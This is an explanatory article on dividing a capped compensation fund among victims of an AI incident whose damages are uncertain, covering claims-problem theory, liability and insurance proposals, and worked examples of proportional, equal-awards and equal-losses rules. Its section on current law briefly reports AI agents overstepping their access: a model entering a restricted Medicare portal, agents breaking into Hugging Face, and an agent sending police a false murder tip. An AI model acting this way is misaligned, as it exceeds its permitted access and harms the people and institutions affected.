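# Dividing a capped compensation fund among victims of an AI incident whose damages are uncertain

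## What is the problem of dividing a capped fund when damages are uncertain?

A compensation fund is a pool of money that pays people for harm they have suffered. Governments and courts have created these funds after oil spills, terrorist attacks and other disasters. Some funds are open-ended, but a capped fund can pay only up to a fixed total, however large the harm turns out to be. The cap may be set by a statute, a treaty, an insurance policy or the remaining assets of a bankrupt company. If the victims' combined losses exceed the cap, the fund cannot pay everyone in full, and somebody has to decide how to divide the money.

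Victims could face this problem after a frontier AI incident, an event in which one of the most capable AI systems causes harm because it malfunctions, acts in a way nobody sanctioned, or is misused. Law and insurance for such incidents are still developing, but any arrangement that caps payouts can run short. One faulty system can affect thousands of organisations at once, and much of the harm may be slow to measure, such as lost customers or stolen data that criminals have not used yet. The fund's administrators may then have to divide too little money without knowing what each victim lost.

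### The claims problem

Dividing a fund that is too small has been studied for longer than dividing one when damages are also uncertain, and it has a settled vocabulary. The money in the fund is called the estate or the endowment, E. A claim, c, is the amount a claimant is owed or says they are owed, and an award, x, is the amount they receive. The shortfall is the total of all claims minus E. When the claims add up to more than the fund, the fund and the list of claims form a claims problem, also called a bankruptcy problem. A division rule is a method that turns any fund and any list of claims into awards.

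Formal study of these problems starts with Barry O'Neill's *A problem of rights arbitration from the Talmud* (1982). O'Neill took property disputes from the Talmud, a compendium of Jewish law, and from other old sources, together with the answers that scholars of the time had given. According to Thomson's survey, *Axiomatic and game-theoretic analysis of bankruptcy and taxation problems* (2014), O'Neill then gave the disputes a common mathematical form and derived several rules for resolving them. The form consists of a set of claimants, a claim for each of them, and an amount of money too small to pay every claim in full.

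*Minimal overlap rules for bankruptcy* (Hendrickx, Borm and colleagues, 2005) opens with a solution by the twelfth-century scholar Ibn Ezra. An estate of 120 faces claims of 30, 40, 60 and 120. Ibn Ezra pictured the claims as overlapping, so that all four claimants want the first 30, three want the next 10, and so on up to the last 60, which only the largest claimant wants. Those who want a slice share it equally. This works only if the estate is no larger than the largest claim. If the estate is 150, nobody claims the top 30, even though the claims add up to 250. O'Neill extended the method to estates of every size.

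The formal approach mainly adds a rule that covers all cases, whereas a judge who divides one estate has to defend only one set of awards. The rule must specify awards for every fund and every list of claims, so people can check how the awards change when the fund grows or a new claimant comes forward.

Thomson lists three conditions that every set of awards must meet: no claimant pays in, no claimant receives more than their claim, and the awards add up to E. The last condition requires paying out all of E, but an administrator who does not yet know the final claims may have good reason to hold some of it back.

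In Ibn Ezra's case the claims exceed the estate by 130, so any division leaves 130 of claims unpaid, and the rule determines only how that shortfall is shared among the claimants. Schlegel (2026), in *Bi-Compositional Division Rules*, follows common usage in the field and calls the unpaid part of a claim, c − x (the claim minus the award), the claimant's loss. This differs from the loss that the victim originally suffered. A claimant who suffered a loss of 60, claims that amount and receives an award of 45 has a loss of 15 in Schlegel's sense.

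Every victim may have proved every dollar of their damages and the total may still exceed a capped fund, so a shortfall doesn't mean that any claim is wrong. In *Networks of Rights in Conflict*, O'Neill describes a common view that when rights conflict, they can't all be valid, and objects that this view leads to extreme outcomes in which some parties get nothing.

Many people would first suggest paying everyone the same percentage of their claim, as modern law often does. Aumann and Maschler (1985), in *Game Theoretic Analysis of a Bankruptcy Problem from the Talmud*, explain the reasoning that each dollar of debt should count the same, whoever is owed it. They doubt that this is the only reasonable system. When the estate is no bigger than the smallest debt, for example, they think equal shares for all the creditors also make good sense. Similar questions arise outside the courts. Schlegel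 came to them through futures exchanges, which sometimes have to cut back traders' winning positions because the losers cannot pay. Gonçalves-Dosantos, Martínez and colleagues (2025), in *Historical claims problems*, mention food rations in refugee camps and water in a drought.

### Four things that may be unknown

As Thomson notes, the claims and the fund in O'Neill's model are known and fixed, and so is the list of claimants. After an accident, any of these may be unknown or may change. Suppose an AI agent inside a bookkeeping service corrupts the accounts of several thousand small firms before anyone stops it.

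The size of a loss may be unknown. A firm can learn within a day that it is a victim but need years to put a figure on the damage, because the repair bill comes quickly and it loses customers more slowly. Until then, its claim c is known only to be above zero. Gonçalves-Dosantos and colleagues include among the standard requirements for a division rule that a claimant whose claim rises should receive at least as much as before. The fund E does not grow with the claim, so any increase for that claimant comes out of the other awards, and each victim therefore has a stake in the size of the others' losses.

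Doubt about causation differs from doubt about the size of a loss. Suppose one of the firms was already deep in debt and closed three months after the incident. The corrupted accounts may have caused the closure, or the firm may have closed anyway. Even if accountants agree to the dollar on what the firm was worth, the claim is either that whole amount or nothing.

A famous Talmudic case resembles this problem. Two people hold a garment, and one claims all of it while the other claims half. Aumann and Maschler observe that these claims cannot both be justified, whereas in a bankruptcy every claim is valid but there is not enough money to pay them all. Some authorities have held for this reason that the garment ruling is irrelevant to debts. Aumann and Maschler accept that the difference is important but see no reason why the same principle of division should not be used for both.

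*Allocation under unknown overlaps* (Abraham and Avraham-Re'em, 2026) insists more strongly on the distinction between claims to a garment and debts. If one person claims the whole garment and two others each claim half, one would want to know whether those two claim the same half before dividing it. Debts don't raise this question because one creditor's debt doesn't overlap with another's.

A firm whose loss may have had another cause fits neither description well. Its claim may be invalid, as with the garment, but that would not make anyone else's claim valid, so the doubtful claims could all be valid or all be invalid. Some claims do overlap, for instance when a firm and its insurer both claim for the same repair bill, but an administrator can usually find those by comparing the paperwork. For the rest, the bankruptcy model seems the better starting point, provided it allows for some claims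 dropping to zero.

The number of claimants is also uncertain. Some of the firms will not have opened the damaged files yet, and some may never connect their trouble with the incident. With E fixed, every award to a latecomer reduces what is left for the others. Gonçalves-Dosantos and colleagues state the usual requirement, called population monotonicity, that no existing claimant should receive more when new claimants arrive. This is a sensible way to share the loss, but it is of little use to an administrator who has already paid the early claimants in full and cannot get the money back.

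Finally, the size of the fund may be uncertain. An insurer may dispute its policy, the company that built the system may go bankrupt, or legal fees may reduce the money available. Schlegel explains two requirements that theorists have for this case. Suppose an administrator announces 150 million dollars, assigns awards, and then finds that only 90 million exists. The administrator could divide the 90 million using either the original claims or the awards already assigned as the new claims. "Composition down" requires both methods to give the same awards. "Composition up" applies when the fund turns out to be larger than expected, for example when 90 million is divided first and another 60 million arrives later. Dividing the extra money among the unpaid parts of the claims must then give the same total awards as dividing 150 million from the start. Some well-known rules fail one of these requirements,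 so under them a claimant's award can depend on how large the administrator first thought the fund was.

Much of the work on uncertainty in Thomson's survey concerns investors, who may lend a business more or less depending on how a division rule would treat them if the business failed. Accident victims made no such decision, but they do decide how much damage to report, so a rule can still influence the size of their claims.

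### Three claimants and two funds

In a small example, an incident harms three claimants, A, B and C. Nobody disputes that it caused their losses or that they are the only victims. Only the size of each loss is uncertain. The evidence gives each loss a floor, the lowest value it could have, and a ceiling, the highest. All amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Claimant | Floor | Midpoint | Ceiling |
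|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| B | 40 | 70 | 100 |
| C | 60 | 110 | 160 |
| Total | 120 | 210 | 300 |

The fund holds 150 in one version of the example and 90 in the other.

With a fund of 150, nobody can say yet whether there is a claims problem. If every loss is at its floor, the fund can pay all three claimants in full and have 30 left over. At the midpoints it is 60 short, and at the ceilings it is 150 short. C's loss is the largest source of uncertainty, accounting for 100 of the 180 between the total at the floors and the total at the ceilings. Even if A and B are both at their floors, the fund runs short once C's loss passes 90. A's own loss is known to within 20, so uncertainty about C's loss puts A's compensation at greater risk than uncertainty about its own.

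A fund of 90 cannot cover even the floors. The shortfall is between 30 and 210, so every claimant can be sure that someone will not be paid in full.

The published theory of uncertain claims fits the smaller fund better. Branzei, Dall'Aglio and Tijs (2013), in *On Bankruptcy Game Theoretic Interval Rules*, assume that the fund is no larger than the total of the floors, which guarantees a claims problem whatever the true losses are. A fund of 90 meets this assumption, but a fund of 150 does not. They also consider a fund that, like the claims, is known only to lie between two values. They try to extend to this case a result that holds for uncertain claims with a fixed fund, but they find counterexamples and leave the question open.

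### Ranges and probabilities

The table gives each claimant a range claim, which consists only of a floor and a ceiling. Branzei and colleagues call this an interval claim and specify that it comes "without any probability distributions attached". The evidence shows that B lost between 40 and 100, but not whether a loss of 60 is more or less likely than a loss of 90. B's midpoint of 70 is therefore not a forecast.

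A claim that includes probabilities gives more information than a range. If B's loss has a 90 percent chance of being 40 and a 10 percent chance of being 100, the expected loss, which is the average of the possible values weighted by their probabilities, is 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 100 = 46. If the two probabilities are swapped, the expected loss is 94, but the range is still 40 to 100. An administrator who replaces the range with its midpoint, 70, is assuming that the high and low possibilities balance out, which the range does not support.

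A range of possible damages is much less informative than probabilities, but it may be all that an honest assessor can defend after the first incident of its kind, when there may be no comparable incidents from which to estimate probabilities. Insurers can estimate them for house fires because there have been so many.

The chance of a shortfall depends on how the losses are related as well as on each claimant's own probabilities. If each of the three losses is either at its floor or at its ceiling, with equal probability, a fund of 150 covers the total in only two of the eight combinations. In those two, B and C are both at their floors and the total is 120 or 140, depending on A. If the losses are independent, all eight combinations are equally likely and the chance of a shortfall is three in four. But the losses may all depend on one fact, such as how long the faulty agent ran before somebody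 noticed. In that case they are all low or all high, and the chance of a shortfall is one in two, even though each claimant's floor, ceiling and probabilities are the same as before.

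## Would victims of a frontier AI incident face a capped fund today?

No government or company seems to have set up a compensation fund for victims of AI incidents. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, argues that work on AI risk has concentrated on preventing harm, and that institutions for compensating people afterwards remain underdeveloped. Tran looks for models in other fields, such as vaccine injuries and nuclear power. For now, victims would have to claim from the AI system's developer, the business that used it, or an insurer. Each has limited money, so victims could end up sharing a sum too small to cover their claims, even though nobody set it up as a fund or decided how to divide it.

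### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI research model got into a restricted statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (EconoTimes, 2026) dates the access to 18 June and OpenAI's notice to the responsible agency to 10 September, twelve weeks later. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the model accessed both public and non-public files. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that the breach may also have extended to three other government systems.

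It's hard to say how much this harmed anyone. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying that "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage". OpenAI's review found no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records.

If Australia had sought compensation from OpenAI, it could have calculated a minimum loss from the hours staff spent investigating the breach and checking other systems. The maximum would depend on what the non-public files contained and whether the agent had in fact reached the other three systems. If investigators later found that patient records had leaked after all, the claimants could grow from one government agency to thousands of patients. Some harm, such as people becoming less willing to trust Medicare with their data, would have no obvious price at any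 stage.

White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to members of the Australian Parliament in October and described new safeguards. It isn't publicly clear whether OpenAI has compensated anyone.

Anyone suing from Australia would also face a company based in another country. Tran describes an earlier case in which an Australian mayor considered suing OpenAI for defamation because ChatGPT had falsely linked the mayor to a bribery scandal. The claim never went ahead, but it raised questions about which country's courts would hear it and which country's law they would apply.

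### What would limit the money

A company can't pay more than it has, whatever a court orders. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, calls a company "judgment proof" when it can't pay all the damages it owes. Suppose the developer responsible for the losses of A, B and C has $90 million and no insurance. The victims will bear any losses above that amount, and the developer has little financial reason to prevent those losses because it won't pay for them.

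Whether the leading AI developers are judgment-proof depends on how bad the incident is. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, considered a sudden liability of $20 billion, roughly the most insurance any one company can buy. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay this, since each had net assets in the hundreds of billions. Smaller companies such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not. Trout was less sure about OpenAI and Anthropic, which had few assets they could sell quickly but might have been able to raise the money from investors. These judgments rest on figures from mid-2025 and may no longer hold, because OpenAI and Anthropic have grown so much since then. But $20 billion is far from the worst case. Friedman mentions Hurricane Katrina, which did about $125 billion of damage, and suggests that an attack on infrastructure carried out with AI could do more.

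A company's market value is a poor guide to what its victims could collect. Much of an AI startup's value lies in its algorithms, reputation and staff, which Trout points out may be worth little in a bankruptcy. After a disaster, investors might put in more money, or they might pull out and take whatever collateral they were promised. The incident that creates the claims could therefore also shrink the fund. This makes the uncertainty about E worse, because E is likely to be smallest when the claims are largest. AI companies do fail. Kahn (2026) notes in *Strict liability is gaining traction* that the chatbot company Character.ai has filed for bankruptcy.

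Insurance adds money, but it has limits too. According to Trout, insurance brokers expect existing policies to cover most of the AI accidents seen so far, such as a chatbot giving a customer false information. But insurers almost always exclude war-like acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, and they limit what they will pay for any single error. In one of Trout's examples, a technology company with a limit of 5 million dollars per claim suffers a data breach that affects 100,000 customers, who file 50 lawsuits. The insurer counts the lawsuits as one claim and pays at most 5 million dollars, or 50 dollars per customer, so the policy works like a capped fund for those customers.

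Many businesses may not know whether they have any cover for AI. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that in March 2026 more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents was "silent", meaning that it came from general policies that don't deal with AI explicitly. Insurers have started to write exclusions, and the paper advises them to exclude losses caused by failures at the companies that supply the underlying models, at least while nobody can insure such losses properly. Three suppliers account for over 80 percent of deployments, so one defect could produce claims from thousands of policyholders at once. The advice is sensible for keeping insurers solvent, but if a faulty model had corrupted the bookkeeping accounts, the victims would lose cover.

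Contracts can also limit compensation. *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, states that frontier developers routinely use contracts with other businesses to avoid liability and pass it on to their customers. A firm with corrupted accounts might have agreed to accept no more than a year's fees in compensation. That reduces the firm's claim, c, without changing E, and may leave more for victims who never signed a contract. Contract limits can even reduce claims enough to eliminate a shortfall, although people's actual losses are much larger than those claims.

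### The law in late 2026

The Trump administration has turned to liability as an alternative to new safety rules. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) names Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI czar David Sacks among those who think existing liability law would work better than new regulation. On 9 October the administration's AI task force told companies to disclose incidents immediately and to "remedy any and all harm". Anthropic had just revealed that one of its agents had tried to fill in visa applications and had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. Kahn reports that neither had much effect, because the agent left some fields of the applications blank and the tip was flagged as spam.

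Taken literally, a duty to remedy all harm has no cap. But the task force didn't provide any money for victims, and legal experts told Eastland that current cybersecurity and product liability laws may not be strong enough to back up that duty. There are also few precedents for deciding whether a model's developer or the business using it should pay.

Senators have introduced bills both to expand and to limit AI developers' liability. In 2025 Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley proposed the AI LEAD Act, which would let people bring federal product liability claims against AI developers. Cynthia Lummis proposed the RISE Act, which would protect developers from some lawsuits if they disclosed enough about their models.

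Kahn also describes growing support for strict liability, under which a company must pay for harm it causes even if it was not careless. In many places, tiger owners are already strictly liable for anyone the tiger hurts. Kahn warns that strict liability could hold back open-source AI and might not work. It also makes it easier for victims to win, which raises the total of valid claims without increasing the developer's limited assets. Unless the law also requires insurance, more people may be entitled to compensation, and each may receive a smaller part of what they are owed.

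The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a debate in the European Parliament on 22 October 2026 in which Socialists and Greens called for a new liability law. Centre-right members replied that the EU already has enough rules in its AI Act. After OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

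The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which explicitly covers software, applies to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive it replaces let member states cap a producer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical items with the same defect, at no less than 70 million ECU (the unit that later became the euro). The revised directive drops this option, so a company that sells a defective AI product in the EU will no longer be able to rely on such a cap. The company's assets and insurance will still limit what victims can collect. Only people can claim under the directive, so it would not help several thousand small firms with corrupted accounts.

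### Proposals for raising more money

Several writers have suggested ways to make more money available for victims' claims. Besides the 2025 article, Trout wrote two shorter papers in 2024. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* proposes limited liability backed by compulsory insurance, and *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* proposes that the government cover disasters that no insurer could. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes raising money from investors.

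| Proposal | Who pays | Limit on the money |
|---|---|---|
| Shared residual liability (Friedman) | The responsible developer, then the other frontier developers | None stated |
| Limited liability with compulsory insurance (Trout, 2024) | The developer and its insurers | A cap, with no exact figure |
| Government indemnity (Trout, 2024) | The government, which charges developers a fee | None stated |
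| Narrow insurance mandate (Trout, 2025) | A specialised insurer, ideally owned by the developers | About $2 billion or more per policy |
| Layered cover (Trout and colleagues, 2026) | Insurers, an industry mutual, bond investors and the government | Size of the layers left open |
| Catastrophe bonds (AI Frontiers, 2026) | Investors | $350–500 million at first, perhaps $3–5 billion later |
| Model strict liability bill (Future of Life Institute) | Frontier developers | None |

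None of these designs includes a rule for dividing the money among victims if it can't cover every claim. This is understandable, since they mainly aim to make developers more careful and to raise money. But most of them would leave a limited amount to share after a large enough disaster.

Friedman would make the rest of the industry pay whatever the responsible developer cannot. Each company's share would depend on how risky it is, judged by measures such as its computing power, model size and AI revenue. Companies would then have a reason to monitor one another. A company could take more risks if its rivals have to cover part of the damages, so Friedman suggests that it should normally pay as much as it can first. There might be exceptions if its collapse would do further harm, for instance by letting a less careful competitor buy its technology.

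Friedman addresses how to divide the bill among the companies, but not how victims would share the money. That question still matters because even the whole industry could run out of money. Friedman's example of a very large disaster is the coronavirus pandemic, which by one estimate cost the United States $16 trillion.

In the first of the 2024 papers, Trout explicitly accepts a cap. Developers would be strictly liable for the worst incidents, victims could claim only from them, and the law would limit the total. Trout argues that a company's solvency already limits its liability, so a legal cap well above that limit, combined with compulsory insurance, is an improvement. A cap much higher than about 200 billion dollars would probably not make developers more careful and might just lead them to do less. A cap near that figure would be about ten times the 20 billion that Trout later gave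 as the limit of commercial insurance. The difference would have to come from the developer or the government, and if neither could pay it, victims would face a shortfall well before their claims reached the legal cap.

The government scheme in Trout's other 2024 paper would charge developers a fee each time they train a large model. The fee would depend on risks estimated in a regular survey of experts, including the developers. To encourage honesty, the survey would reward answers that turn out to be more common than respondents predicted. Trout recommends spending the fees on safety research and other public programmes, so they would not build up into a reserve for victims. Victims would have to rely on the government's promise to pay.

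Trout's 2025 proposal is a narrower insurance requirement. It would apply only to the few frontier developers and cover only specified catastrophes, and insurers could not exclude things like infrastructure failure. Trout spoke to insurers and concluded that few would offer much more than 500 million dollars of cover on their own. Governments might therefore need to encourage developers to form a mutual, which is an insurer owned by its customers, or force insurers to pool the risk. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an obvious interest in more AI insurance being sold. Still, a 2 billion dollar policy would be a large improvement on one that excludes the disaster.

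Trout and colleagues combine several of these ideas in a scheme partly modeled on the American Price-Anderson scheme for nuclear accidents. Private insurers would pay for the first part of a disaster, a mutual insurer and bond investors would cover further layers, and the government would cover what private money can't. They think private markets could handle losses in the low tens of billions of dollars, with some strain. Their chart of the layers is only illustrative, so it's impossible to tell how often claims would reach the top layer. It's also not settled whether the government's commitment would have a limit, and without one there would be no shortfall to divide.

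Catastrophe bonds come closest to a capped fund in the strict sense. Investors put up money at the start, a separate legal entity holds it, and the developer pays them a high rate of return for taking the risk. If a defined catastrophe happens, the investors lose some or all of their money, which goes towards compensation. AI Frontiers estimates that five developers might each pay about 10 million dollars a year. At an annual cost of 10 to 14 percent of the amount covered, their combined 50 million would support roughly 350 to 500 million dollars of cover. Since the money is already set aside, it would survive the developer's bankruptcy, but it can't grow after an incident if losses are larger than expected. Trout and colleagues are sceptical that bonds could supply much of the total, and point out that bonds make up only about 0.5 percent of cyber insurance cover.

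When the money becomes available depends on the bond's trigger. A court award of damages would be an accurate trigger but a slow one. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining unauthorised access to a set amount of resources, would be faster but might trigger the bond in the wrong cases. AI Frontiers suggests combining the two, so that the event moves the money into escrow and a court's finding of liability releases it. Victims would know early how much money there was, but might wait years to receive any of it.

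The Future of Life Institute's model bill, written for American states to adopt, sets no cap on liability. Frontier developers would be strictly liable for all the catastrophic harm their models cause, and contract terms could not limit the amount. If several developers had contributed to a model, a victim could recover everything from any one of them. But the bill doesn't require insurance or create a fund, so in practice the developers' assets would be the limit. The state could also seek civil penalties, with no limit per violation if the incident had disrupted critical infrastructure. The bill gives victims no priority over the state, so if a developer were close to insolvency, the penalties could reduce the money left to compensate them.

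Uncertain damages can also make it unclear whether the bill applies. It covers only catastrophic harm, and one way to qualify is for property damage to exceed a billion dollars within twelve months. If an incident hurts nobody and doesn't damage critical infrastructure, and assessors put the property damage between 600 million and 1.4 billion dollars, nobody can tell whether any victim has a claim under the bill until the assessors know more, because each victim's right to compensation depends on how much the others lost. A bond that pays out once losses across the industry pass a certain level would have the same problem.

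### A clause for sharing a shortfall

An older draft regulation, which never became law, does include a rule for sharing a shortfall. The European Parliament attached it to a 2020 resolution, *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence*, which asked the Commission for new legislation. The draft would have made operators of high-risk AI systems strictly liable for harm and required them to carry insurance. Article 5 would have capped compensation at 2 million euros for death or injury, and at 1 million euros for property damage or for serious non-material harm that led to a verifiable economic loss.

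Under the second paragraph of Article 5, if one operation of an AI system harms several people and their combined compensation exceeds the maximum, each person's payment "shall be reduced pro-rata" until the total fits. This is the proportional rule, under which everyone receives the same percentage of what they are owed. For example, if three injured people are owed 0.5, 1.5 and 2 million euros, their claims total 4 million. With a maximum of 2 million, each would receive half, or 0.25, 0.75 and 1 million.

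These sums are very low for an incident with many victims. If one operation of a system seriously injured a hundred people, they would receive an average of 20,000 euros each. The preamble to the draft justifies a low ceiling on the grounds that the regulation "only refers to the harm or damage of a single person". This doesn't fit well with a clause that makes any number of people share the same 2 million. The European Parliament partly foresaw the problem, because the preamble also encourages member states to set up temporary special compensation funds when collective damages far exceed the ceilings. It does not explain who would pay into these funds or how to divide them.

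Even the pro-rata clause in Article 5 can be read in two ways. Suppose two people have injuries worth 2 million and 6 million euros, and the operator owes at most 2 million in total. If the operator first cuts the larger claim to the individual maximum of 2 million, each person gets 1 million. If the operator applies the percentage to the original losses instead, they get 0.5 million and 1.5 million.

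Article 5 also gives no guidance for cases where some losses are still unknown. The right percentage depends on the total of all the claims, so an operator who pays the first victim before the others have finished counting their losses has to guess it.

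## How do the three simplest rules divide a fund?

The pro-rata clause in the European Parliament's draft is one way to share a shortfall. Two other rules are almost as simple. Constrained equal awards (CEA) gives every claimant the same amount, but never more than their claim. Constrained equal losses (CEL) makes every claimant lose the same amount, but never more than their claim. To compare the three, suppose the losses in the example are known and equal the midpoints, so that A claims $30 million, B claims $70 million and C claims $110 million, for a total, T, of $210 million.

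### Formulas and procedures

The proportional rule pays every victim the same percentage of their claim. Each award is x = (E/T) × c, where E is the fund, T is the total of all claims and c is the victim's claim. If the claims total 210, a fund of 150 pays 150/210, or 71.4 percent, of each claim.

The formula for CEA is x = min(c, λ), where λ is the common amount that makes the awards add up to E. The clerk can find λ without solving an equation. They divide the fund by the number of claimants, pay in full anyone who claims no more than this equal share, and divide the remaining money equally among the others, repeating the step if necessary. With a fund of 150, the first equal share is 50. A claims only 30 and receives it, which leaves 120 for B and C, or 60 each. Both claim more than 60, so each receives 60.

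Under CEL, a claimant with claim c receives x = max(0, c − μ), where μ is the common loss. The clerk divides the shortfall instead of the fund. With a fund of 150, the shortfall is 60, so each claimant loses 20. With a fund of 90, the shortfall is 120. An equal split would be 40 each, but A claims only 30 and can't lose more. A therefore receives nothing, and B and C split the remaining 90 of the shortfall, losing 45 each.

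| Fund | Rule | A (claims 30) | B (claims 70) | C (claims 110) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | Proportional | 21.4 | 50 | 78.6 |
| 150 | CEA | 30 | 60 | 60 |
| 150 | CEL | 10 | 50 | 90 |
| 90 | Proportional | 12.9 | 30 | 47.1 |
| 90 | CEA | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 90 | CEL | 0 | 25 | 65 |

Thomson traces the proportional rule to Aristotle and the other two rules to Maimonides, a twelfth-century Jewish legal scholar. Maimonides applied CEA to creditors whose loans carried the same date. If a debtor owed three creditors 100, 200 and 300 but had only 500, they received 100, 200 and 200. He applied equal losses to auctions of property dedicated to the Temple. If three people bid 10, 20 and 24 coins, all withdrew, and the item then sold for 3, each owed the Temple 7.

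### Whom each rule favours

CEA favours small claims because an equal payment covers a larger share of a small claim than of a large one. CEL favours large claims because an equal loss also takes a larger share of a small claim. With a fund of 150, CEA pays A in full, B 86 percent of its claim and C 55 percent, while CEL pays them 33, 71 and 82 percent.

The difference is clearest as the fund grows from zero. Under CEA, A is paid in full once the fund reaches 90, but C is not paid in full until the fund reaches 210, which covers every claim. Under CEL, C receives all of the first 40. B then starts to receive a share, and A gets nothing until the fund passes 120.

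The choice of rule matters much less to B, so the argument would mostly be between A and C. B's award is between 50 and 60 with the larger fund and between 25 and 30 with the smaller one, because its claim happens to equal the average.

Schlegel proves that, for every claims problem, CEA produces the most equal awards of the three rules and CEL the least equal. One set of awards counts as more equal than another if its smallest award is at least as large, its two smallest awards add up to at least as much, and so on. With a fund of 150, the smallest award is 30 under CEA, 21.4 under the proportional rule and 10 under CEL, and the two smallest add up to 90, 71.4 and 60 respectively.

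More equal awards do not always help the people most in need. A loss of 30 million could ruin one company and barely affect another, but these rules use only the size of the claims. CEA protects small claims, which may belong to large companies.

### Properties that all three rules share

Theorists compare rules by checking which general requirements they meet. The most basic requirement, equal treatment of equals, is that two claimants with the same claim must receive the same award. A fund that pays claims in the order they arrive fails this requirement, because if two firms have identical losses, the one that files a day earlier could be paid in full and the other could get nothing. A stronger requirement, order preservation, is that a claimant with a larger claim must receive at least as much as one with a smaller claim, and the unpaid part of the larger claim must also be at least as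 large.

Monotonicity includes the two earlier requirements about rising claims and new claimants, and also requires that no award fall if the fund grows. All three rules satisfy these requirements, but they can respond very differently to the same change. Suppose accountants re-examine B's loss and raise their estimate from 70 to 100, while the fund stays at 150.

| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
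| Proportional | 18.8 (down 2.7) | 62.5 (up 12.5) | 68.8 (down 9.8) |
| CEA | 30 (no change) | 60 (no change) | 60 (no change) |
| CEL | 0 (down 10) | 70 (up 20) | 80 (down 10) |

This matters when damages are uncertain. Under CEA, the administrator wouldn't need an exact figure for B's loss, because any figure of 60 or more leads to the same awards. CEL is the most sensitive of the three here, and A loses its whole award because someone else's claim is corrected. But Schlegel shows that, for a family of rules that includes these three, changing one claim never changes anyone's award by more than the change in that claim.

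A rule is consistent if any group of claimants could pool their awards, apply the rule again among themselves, and each receive the same amount as before. Under CEL with a fund of 150, A and C together receive 100 on claims of 140. If they apply CEL to that 100, each loses 20, so they again receive 10 and 90. The proportional rule and CEA are also consistent. This helps an administrator because some claimants can take their awards and leave without giving the others a reason to reopen the division.

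Some sensible-looking rules are inconsistent. *Integrating Proportionality and Egalitarianism in Claims Problems* (Bandyopadhyay, Ertemel and colleagues, 2026) discusses a rule that first pays everyone the amount of the smallest claim, if the fund can afford it, and then divides the rest in proportion to the unpaid claims. In the example, everyone gets 30, and the other 60 goes to B and C in the ratio 40 to 80, making the awards 30, 50 and 70. But if A leaves with its 30, the smallest remaining claim is 70, and the remaining 120 isn't enough to pay that amount to both B and C. The rule then splits the 120 equally, so B gains 10 at C's expense even though their losses haven't changed.

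### Dividing the money or dividing the shortfall

An administrator can think of the job as dividing a fund of 150 or a shortfall of 60. Every rule R has a dual, which uses R to divide the shortfall as if it were the fund, then subtracts each victim's share of the shortfall from their claim. The dual therefore awards c − R(c, T − E).

The dual of CEA is CEL. If the clerk divides the shortfall of 60 by CEA, each claimant loses 20, which gives the CEL awards of 10, 50 and 90. The proportional rule is its own dual, or self-dual, because paying everyone 71.4 percent is the same as making everyone lose 28.6 percent. A self-dual rule has the advantage that its awards are the same whether the clerk divides the fund or the shortfall. It must also pay half of every claim when the fund is half of the total claims. With a fund of 105, the proportional rule pays 15, 35 and 55, whereas CEA pays 30, 37.5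 and 37.5.

### The case for each rule

*Priority Rules and Other Inequitable Rationing Methods* (Moulin, 1998) gives a good theoretical reason to begin with the proportional rule, CEA and CEL. They are the only rules that treat equal claims equally, are consistent, and satisfy composition up, composition down and scale invariance. Composition up and composition down are the two requirements about a fund that turns out larger or smaller than expected. Scale invariance means that multiplying the fund and all the claims by the same number multiplies every award by that number.

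Schlegel drops scale invariance and finds that the three rules then belong to one continuous family. A single number, θ, determines how equal the awards are. For any θ other than zero, the awards satisfy

e^(θx) − 1 = λ(e^(θc) − 1),

with λ again chosen to use up the fund. At θ = 0 the rule is proportional. It approaches CEA as θ becomes very negative and CEL as θ becomes very large. With a fund of 150 and θ = −0.02, the awards in the example are about 25, 52 and 73. If every amount were a tenth as large, the same θ would give a division much closer to proportional. A legislature might want to divide larger sums more equally in this way, but it would have to defend a particular value of θ, and it's hard to see how.

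To choose among the original three, one needs properties on which they differ.

| Property | Proportional | CEA | CEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-duality | Yes | No | No |
| Full payment for small enough claims | No | Yes | No |
| No effect from any part of a claim above E | No | Yes | No |
| No payment for small claims in a severe shortage | No | No | Yes |
| Same result if uncontested money goes out first | No | No | Yes |

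The familiar argument for the proportional rule is that each dollar of debt should count the same, but the rule also has a formal basis. According to *Characterizations of Proportional Division Value in TU-Games via Fixed-Population Consistency* (2025), the economist Peyton Young proved in 1988 that it is the only rule that is self-dual and satisfies a composition requirement. Both conditions are needed, since the Talmud rule is also self-dual. *Bankruptcy Rules for Strategic Agents* (2026) describes another justification, found by O'Neill, which is that claimants can't gain by merging or splitting their claims. *Stable partitions for proportional generalized claims problems* (2023) describes the proportional rule as the most common in practice.

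The proportional rule's main weakness is that one enormous claim can take nearly all of the money. If the fund holds 90 and C's claim is 1,100 instead of 110, A's proportional award falls from 12.9 to 2.25. C could never receive more than 90, so arguably the part of its claim above 90 should make no difference. CEA ignores that part, and A still receives 30.

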